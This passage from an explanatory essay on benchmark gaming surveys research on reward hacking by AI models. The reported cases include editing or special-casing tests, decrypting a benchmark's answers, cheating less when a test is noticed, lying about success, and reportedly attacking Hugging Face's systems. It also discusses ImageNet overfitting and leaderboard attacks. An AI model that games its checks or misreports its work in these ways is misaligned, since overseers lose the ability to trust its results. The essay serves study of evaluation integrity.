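Machine-learning researchers usually call gaming by a model *reward hacking*. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered the tests or the scoring code, or obtained the answer the grader would check their work against. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

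These counts may be too low. METR checked an older model's runs for cheating in two ways. It found three cases by looking for suspiciously high scores and four by having another model read the records. Two cases were on both lists, so the methods found five in total. If each method misses cases independently of the other, the best estimate of the true number is 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or six. Both methods would probably miss well-disguised cheating.

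Instructions against cheating made little difference to o3 on one task. It planned to cheat in 16 of 20 attempts without them, 19 when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and 14 when METR asked it not to reward hack. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in all ten runs, but in only three of ten after adding an instruction more specific to the situation. People attempting METR's tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but METR rarely saw that.

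Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its 2026 cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. All five models attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

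| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are attempts, and AISI believes none of them inflated its published results, because its staff read the records by hand. Asking the models would not have been enough, since they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

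Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

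The coding company Cursor examined scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the test that OpenAI recommended and later disowned. It used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, and the model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Claude had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. This figure comes from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The overview also describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on a test.

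The newest models may cheat much less. In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests each model in 25 scenarios with a tempting shortcut. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan and AISI used different tasks and definitions, so these results don't establish that OpenAI has cut cheating from 12.6% to 0.8%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling such rates and recommends that each report specify how much opportunity the model had to cheat.

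### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

It can be difficult to judge whether a particular run involved cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this problem by making honest success impossible. They took coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the *one-off* version, they changed one expected result, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3 to pass. In the *conflicting* version, they kept the original test and added a second one that required a different result for the same input. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so the ideal score is zero.

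On the conflicting version of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Claude mostly edited the tests, despite the instruction. The OpenAI models used more varied tricks, such as code that recognised a particular test and gave it the result it wanted. GPT-5's results show how far the rate depends on the set-up:

| Tasks given to GPT-5 | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
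| SWE-bench, one-off | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | 54% |
| The same, with looser instructions | 66% |
| The same, with a way to stop and call for a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting, with looser instructions | 92% |
| The same, with the strictest instructions | 1% |

LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained programming problems. Strict instructions almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on these problems, but only reduced o3's cheating rate from over 85% to 33%. Giving the models the option to call for a person worked well for both OpenAI models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve.

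Some passes are stronger evidence of cheating than others. A programmer who finds that a test contradicts a loosely worded description may reasonably trust the test. A model that does so on the one-off version has disobeyed its instructions but may not have meant to deceive anyone, which could be why GPT-5 passed more one-off tasks than conflicting ones. A pass on the conflicting version is much harder to explain innocently, because the code has to return two different answers to the same question.

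### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In early 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes stopped researching the question and looked for the test itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model, after an ordinary search, remarked on the question's unusual structure, suspected a test, worked out which one it was and obtained the protected answers. Rogero reports that this succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen.

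Unintended solutions hardly affected the score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its test results, corrects for all of them, including answers that had leaked onto the web. In the version of the test where several copies of the model work together, Anthropic flagged 11 such solutions, blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight right. Its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, which matches the loss of three questions out of 1,266. The same correction lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

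A model that recognises a test could also behave better during it, which would make measured rates of cheating too low. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | With the line |
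|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a model could have a low cheating rate on a test like Gray Swan's either because it rarely cheats or because it can tell when somebody is checking. Reading what models write about being tested may not show which explanation is right. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, but the newer model may have noticed just as often without writing it down.

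### Graders that credit fluent failure

Some tasks have no test that a program can run, and checking the outcome may be too slow or too risky, for instance if it requires issuing a real refund. Developers then often use a second language model to read the record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. This grader may pass an agent that confirmed the customer's identity, explained its plan and signed off politely, even though the booking failed, because the record reads well. Model graders also make simpler mistakes, such as one in the ten-benchmark audit that did not flag that 45 + 8 is not 63.

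Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured the *false-pass rate*, the share of failed runs that a grader passes. On TAU-bench, where the database shows what really happened, a grader with ordinary written criteria had a false-pass rate of 17.3%. The rate was 11.5% after the researchers had a program repeatedly revise the criteria to better match known outcomes.

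If a grader passes every real success, the reported score is

reported success = true success + (1 − true success) × false-pass rate

| True success | Reported, with 17.3% false passes | Reported, with 11.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 91.2% |

The error raises weak agents' scores the most, because they have more failures that can be miscounted as successes. An agent that is 40 points worse than another appears only 33 points worse.

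The evidence for the improvement is weak. Quinn and colleagues say the new criteria credit failures about half as often, but the rate fell by only a third, from 17.3% to 11.5%. The difference comes entirely from three runs, all in favour of the new criteria, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. One small 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and grader, so a stronger grader might make fewer of these mistakes.

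Stronger graders can still accept a bad excuse. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in solutions that passed the tests on impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop Django from using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. The agent wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility", which the grader accepted. As with a reward model, training against such a grader would reward persuasive excuses along with good work.

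### A bug in the test or a habit from training

One could regard all this as a problem with tests. The agent was graded on passing and it passed, so the benchmark's designers should close the loophole. The do-nothing agent on TAU-bench supports this reading, since it has no habits, and so does GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% after a change of instructions. Alternatively, models may have learned in training to look for loopholes. Developers train coding agents on tasks much like those in benchmarks, using reinforcement learning that rewards whatever passes the tests.

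Closing the loophole helps show whether a model tends to cheat, because a bug can explain why cheating succeeds but not why a model keeps looking for a way to cheat when there is none. Gui set 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including Linux, in an environment with no internet access and no trace of the later repairs. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui concludes that the models had learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer.

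Some of the searches may have been innocent. Gui's most serious category includes looking through the software installed on the computer, but one of the 20 tasks was to repair a faulty link to an installed library, and looking there would be sensible. Gui did not observe the models' training, so the experiment can't show where the behaviour came from, but it is good evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on a working loophole. METR saw something similar in 2025, when o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed were there.

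Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence about the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, made from it by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers only one family of models, and the training also changed much else about the model. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with loopholes left in the tasks for only one copy, and then test both in a sealed environment like Gui's. If only the copy trained with loopholes went looking for answers, the loopholes would be the cause.

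METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat was in line with what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. So at least in that case, o3 hadn't misunderstood the task. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable models are and how often they cheat, and takes this as a sign that the details of training matter a great deal.

If the habit comes from training, fixing a benchmark will make its scores more accurate, but agents will keep the habit in other work. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions, where no benchmark score was at stake, by the research organisation Transluce. Transluce looked for agents that lied about succeeding or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

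## When heavily used tests held up: ImageNet and FrontierMath

Researchers in image recognition tuned their models to the same test photographs for years, and most of the progress they measured was real. The photographs come from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The goal is a model that can identify what any photograph shows, and the proxy is accuracy, the share of test photographs the model puts in the right category. In 2012 a neural network beat all other methods on ImageNet and started what Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls a "deep learning revolution".

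From then on, anyone with a new design could try many settings on the same photographs and publish the best result. As in the hiring test, the top score among many candidates overstates the winner's quality, and researchers across the field selected winners this way for years. Many researchers therefore expected the models to have overfitted to those photographs.

### A second ImageNet test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test the same way as the old one. They collected photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site ImageNet had used, and kept to a similar upload period. They then paid online workers to look at grids of 48 photographs and pick those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of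 how plainly it shows the category. The grids also contained photographs from the old test, so the team could choose new ones with similar selection frequencies. The finished test had ten photographs per category, 10,000 in all.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which for the best model was equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new test | Place, old test | Place, new test |
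|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet (the 2012 network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 photographs it rarely moves a score by more than a point. That leaves overfitting and harder photographs, which predict different patterns. The later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test, so if tuning had inflated the scores, those models should have lost the most. Instead, they tended to lose slightly less. The results fit a straight line:

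new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that improved from 70% to 80% on the old test would improve from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new one, a gain of 11.1 points. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, which has smaller pictures and which researchers had probably tuned to even more heavily. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. They acknowledge that these results don't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same number of points.

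The difficulty of the photographs mattered a great deal. The team made three versions of the new test from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| How the team chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those that at least 70% of workers picked | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten that workers picked most often in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

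Even the matched version was probably harder than the old test. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a photograph is. If most photographs in the pool are unclear, one that scores well with the first ten workers was partly lucky and will on average score worse with the next ten. This is the regressional effect again, in the construction of the test. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for this bias. By their estimate, only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points either way, so overfitting can account for little more than that.

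The old scores still overstated the models' accuracy. When Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10, the people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for models as on the old pictures. The higher-scoring of two models was usually the better one, but it would have been wrong to treat 83% on ImageNet as a model's accuracy on photographs in general.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

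Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because nobody has to build a second test. The organiser normally splits the test data at random into public and private parts. Entrants submit answers for both but see only their public score, which they can try to raise by submitting again. The private score decides the winner. Neither part should be harder than the other, so a public score well above the private one suggests overfitting.

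In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of them, the two scores rose together. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap between the scores was within about two points and was negative about as often as positive. The other five had obvious defects. One had not split its data properly, and the other four had very little test data. One of those four had only 90 public test examples, and another drew its roughly 4,000 examples from just seven people.

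The busiest of these competitions received more than 35,000 submissions, and even the top tenth showed little sign of overfitting. In another, run by the insurer Allstate, the public scores of the top tenth were about one point too high. Under a stricter statistical test, gaps were often larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the best submissions. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting sometimes occurred but was usually too small to matter, and they suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

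Small effects can still decide a prize. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score.

### Why reuse did less harm than feared

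One reason is that the competing models were alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, 2019) shows that ImageNet models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and proves that this limits overfitting. Suppose two equally good models are each expected to get 75% of 10,000 photographs right. If their mistakes were independent, only one of them would be right on about 37.5% of the photographs, and their scores would typically differ by about 0.6 points by chance. If only one is right on just 5% of the photographs, the typical difference is about 0.2 points. Luck therefore inflates the best score among many similar models much less than the best score among many unrelated ones.

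The way researchers use a test also matters. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that raises a public score without any knowledge of the task. The attacker repeatedly submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines the slight advantage that each of these submissions has over chance. By a rough calculation, 400 random submissions to a public test of 4,000 questions would produce a vote that is right on about 57% of them, but on only half of any other questions.

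The attack works because an ordinary leaderboard gives an exact score for every submission. Blum and Hardt propose to reveal less, using a rule they call the *Ladder*:

1. The leaderboard stores each team's best published score.
2. When a new submission arrives, the program scores it without showing the result.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a fixed margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and stores it as the new best.
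4. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again.

With a margin of one point, a team whose submissions score 70.0, 70.4, 70.8 and 71.3 would see 70, 70, 70 and 71. The published score can rise at most about 100 times between 0 and 100, however many submissions the team makes, so the team can't learn much from the small fluctuations that the attack relies on.

Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. The Ladder's worst possible error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by 10 and the Ladder's worst possible error by about 1.3. Blum and Hardt also took 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition and ranked them with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking was nearly the same as the one from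 Kaggle's own method, so the protection did little harm, though this competition had little overfitting to prevent. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, a paper from the following year, found that the Ladder itself can allow severe overfitting when the test is small.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a *reusable holdout*, which also limits how much researchers learn about the held-out data. The researcher can look freely at the training data but can only ask a program about the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, so the researcher learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. This protects the held-out data even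 if the researcher bases each question on all the earlier answers, as long as the program limits how often it reveals a difference.

Few ImageNet researchers used either method. But Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who checks only whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. This may explain why the ImageNet test lasted so well, though Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour this explanation over those based on the limited range of models.

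### Scores, rankings and language models

These studies date from 2015 to 2020, and the ones on ImageNet and Kaggle share many researchers. Training conditions have also changed since then. ImageNet models learned from a fixed set of photographs that did not include the test images, whereas a language model's training data may include test material, as with SWE-bench Verified.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested language models in roughly the way the new ImageNet test had tested image models. It used GSM1k, a new set of arithmetic word problems that people wrote in the style of the public benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K questions also tended to lose more, which suggests that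 those questions had leaked into their training data. Unlike the drop on ImageNet, this one was uneven across models, so it could change which of two models scored higher.

Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the Ladder and co-wrote the Kaggle study, now calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts that scores can give a skewed picture of what models can do, especially when they are compared with people. But according to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book, he finds that benchmarks contribute to science mainly by ranking models rather than by measuring any one of them.

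This distinction affects how to build a test. Hardt's group found that for comparing models, it is better to collect one unreliable label per example than to have several people label each one to guard against mistakes, as *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains. With one label each, the same labelling effort covers more examples. Wrong labels lower every model's score, but if they lower all the scores in much the same way, the ranking stays the same.

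A ranking is no more reliable than a score when the distortion affects some models more than others, as when Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to please Arena's voters. Hardt and colleagues have worked on correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 70% and model B 60%, but only A's developer has trained on similar questions. After both models train on the same material, A still scores 70% and B scores 72%, which shows that B has more potential on the task. This comparison is less useful to a customer, who will use the models as released and may be better off with A.

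### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps unpublished. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology news site QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and describes the tier as saturated, meaning there is almost no room for improvement.

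There was an obvious reason to distrust such a score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of the tier's 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI held out the other 20. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight problems over two runs:

| | Problems | Solved by GPT-5 Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had access | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Held out | 20 | 5 | 25% |

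If OpenAI's access had helped, the first share should have been higher. With so few problems, chance alone would put five or more of the eight in the held-out group about 18% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence of which group was easier. Perfect knowledge of the 28 problems alone would give GPT-6 Astra a score of only 58%. If the revised version kept the same split, the model must have solved at least 19 of the 20 held-out problems to reach 98%.

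Open problems provide evidence from outside any test, and their answers can't leak because nobody has them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous problem of all. FrontierMath's rising score had therefore tracked a real, general improvement in solving mathematical problems. With the score at 98%, the tier can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, but this doesn't make the earlier results wrong.

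Counts of solved problems also need careful reading. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got a result on about 9% of them. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Full solutions make up 63% of the 372 results, or about 6% of the problems given to the model, and another 27% of the results settle special cases. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case, and the others required general arguments.

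### The medallists' objection

Before that release, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

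The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then study the ideas, simplify them and connect them to earlier work, until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies now often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited the work they build on. Mathematicians also use problems to develop students' skills, and a quick answer from a model doesn't do that. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

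This is closer to what happened to £M3 than to gaming. £M3 was still counted accurately, but it stopped indicating spending. Similarly, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a real solution, whoever or whatever finds it. A solution was reliable evidence of human understanding as long as people had to do the solving, but it may not be now, even if every company reports its results honestly.

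The declaration presents no evidence that understanding has already suffered, and some reactions to OpenAI's release suggest that people can learn from AI proofs. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be both used it, and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer thus learned that a known idea applies more widely than expected. But he had already used the technique in a recent paper, and most readers would have found it harder to recognise. The example also supports the medallists' concern about credit, since the solutions built on human work.

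More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by 18 September, but Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published an explanation of why he had not. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which also builds such systems, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it "may take a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces, as it sometimes does with human proofs. Like Nguyen, the medallists think that AI's ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them, but they disagree with him about whether this will happen when results arrive hundreds at a time.

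## What protects a measure, and how well

Held-out tests and the Ladder limit what developers can learn about a benchmark's questions, but neither helps if the questions never measured the right thing. A test designer can reduce that risk by writing down which ability the test should measure before choosing any questions.

### Defining the goal first

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often AI benchmark developers do this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model and then people screened those, leaving 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same set of questions about these papers.

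| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions concerned ideas that people define differently, such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting to a conference.

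Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers do eight things: define the ability being tested, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, disclose the limits of any older test they reuse, prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and explain why the score supports their claims. A benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators, for example, will contain only numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so it won't show how a model handles harder ones. Few benchmarks report uncertainty, but it matters when comparing models. If two models each have about an 80% chance of answering any question correctly and their mistakes are independent, their scores on 500 questions will differ by three points or more nearly a quarter of the time.

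The checklist mostly narrows what people can claim from scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. The problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics but want more clarity from anyone who uses it as evidence of logical reasoning.

Bean and colleagues' review counts good practices but does not test how much they help, for example by checking whether benchmarks with careful definitions predict performance in real use better than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses a way to test part of this with benchmark scores. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (*convergent validity*), and the scores should agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant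 validity*). If two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 both with each other and with a history test, they may only be measuring which models are better in general.

### Weaker rewards for partial measures

Even a careful definition may include things that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward the measurable part in that case. Their example is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which a standardised test covers, or on curiosity and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. A bonus for test results makes the teacher work harder, but it also draws time away from the untested teaching. In words, their formula for the best bonus is

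best bonus = (value of a tested hour − untested hours displaced × value of an untested hour) ÷ (1 + cost of risk)

The "untested hours displaced" are the hours of untested work the teacher gives up for each extra hour of tested work. The cost of risk grows with how much luck affects test results and how much the teacher dislikes unpredictable pay.

Suppose an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 6, and a teacher on a fixed salary willingly spends ten hours a week on each. Each extra hour of tested work displaces half an hour of untested work. Ignoring risk, the best bonus is 6 − 0.5 × 6, or 3. The last column of the table shows the change, compared with paying no bonus, in the value of the teaching minus the teacher's cost of effort.

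| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Untested hours | Net gain over no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 26 | 2 | −48 |

Paying the full value of a tested hour achieves no more than paying no bonus, and a larger bonus does harm. Someone who saw only the test results would see an improvement in every row. If each tested hour displaced a full untested hour of equal value, the best bonus would be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom give this as one reason so many people work for fixed wages. But if doing either task makes the other easier, the best bonus is higher than the value of the tested hour alone.

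This may help explain why the two NHS targets had such different effects. The target for new eye patients displaced follow-up care, whereas a faster decision in A&E was probably often part of better care. But Holmstrom and Milgrom did not study either case, and it is hard to predict how much unmeasured work a target will displace.

Another of their remedies is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and the rest to another, so that the employer can pay the first for results and the second a fixed wage. This fails when the tasks are hard to separate, as writing code quickly and writing it well probably are.

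The formula is a mathematical result, and there is only indirect evidence that employers behave as it predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees bear the loss if they neglect a restaurant's long-term value, but managers don't, so a strong sales bonus would be riskier for a manager's employer. This fits the model, though franchisees and managers may differ in other ways. The model also assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus. If they don't, weak rewards still protect the measure, but people do little work.

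Manheim also suggests limiting the pressure by rewarding people for reaching an adequate level instead of for the highest number. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus at a certain level of sales has less reason to pester customers after reaching it. Early stopping does something similar in model training. But a threshold can itself become a target, whether it is a minimum or a maximum. Manheim cites the safety researcher Steven Shorrock, who describes how airlines began to schedule crews as close as possible to the legal maximum of duty hours. Crews may now work more than they did before the limit existed.

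### Paired measures and diagnostics

A manager who can't weaken the rewards can add a second measure that would get worse if people abused the first. At Orange Portails, comparing the ticket count with the delivery time for new services would have given managers a reason to ask what was in the tickets. Google's engineers likewise found a second fault in Drive only when they compared user-uptime with the older success ratio.

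To choose the second measure, someone has to guess how people will exploit the first. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which a measure's designers, before introducing it, imagine how they would cheat on it. Sales staff, for instance, can raise this month's figure by pushing customers to buy things they don't need, but this should show up later as fewer repeat purchases or lower satisfaction. The designers shouldn't respond by prescribing every step of the work. A school that counts classroom hours discourages lesson planning, but if it also sets hours for planning and every other useful activity, teachers can't choose what their pupils need.

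Pairing two measures works badly if people can game both in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects gives schools less reason to drop science, but it doesn't stop cheating on tests, and it takes up more teaching time. Each measure also costs money to collect and needs its own checks. Combining the measures into one score makes gaming harder, but it also makes it harder to see what to improve.

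Manheim also describes ways to keep people from knowing exactly what will count. A school authority could test all ten subjects but draw two at random at the end of the year to decide the schools' ratings. Each subject would have a 20% chance of counting, so a school that neglected any of them would be taking a risk. This is somewhat unfair, because two equally good schools could get different ratings depending on the draw. Secret measures protect only as long as they stay secret, and people start to infer them from who gets rewarded. Whoever chooses the weights after seeing the results can use them to favour someone.

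Another option is to use a measure only as a *diagnostic*, to find problems, with no reward or penalty attached. England's Year 1 phonics check, for five- and six-year-olds, began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties, and one study found it useful for this. But Manheim cites research showing how it soon became a way to judge schools and teachers. This can happen to any diagnostic that produces a number for each school, because officials can start comparing the numbers at any time. Amazon's ranking of AI use, KiroRank, suggests that even a promise not to judge anyone by the number may not be enough.

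Manheim supports his advice with reasoning and examples, but he doesn't measure how much each technique reduces gaming. Pre-gaming probably takes the least effort to try of these techniques.

### Finding faulty questions

Some errors only show up when somebody looks at individual cases. Benchmarks often contain thousands of questions, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to choose which ones experts should read. They assume that a model's average score sums up its ability on the test. It follows that the chance of a correct answer must have this form, known as the Rasch model:

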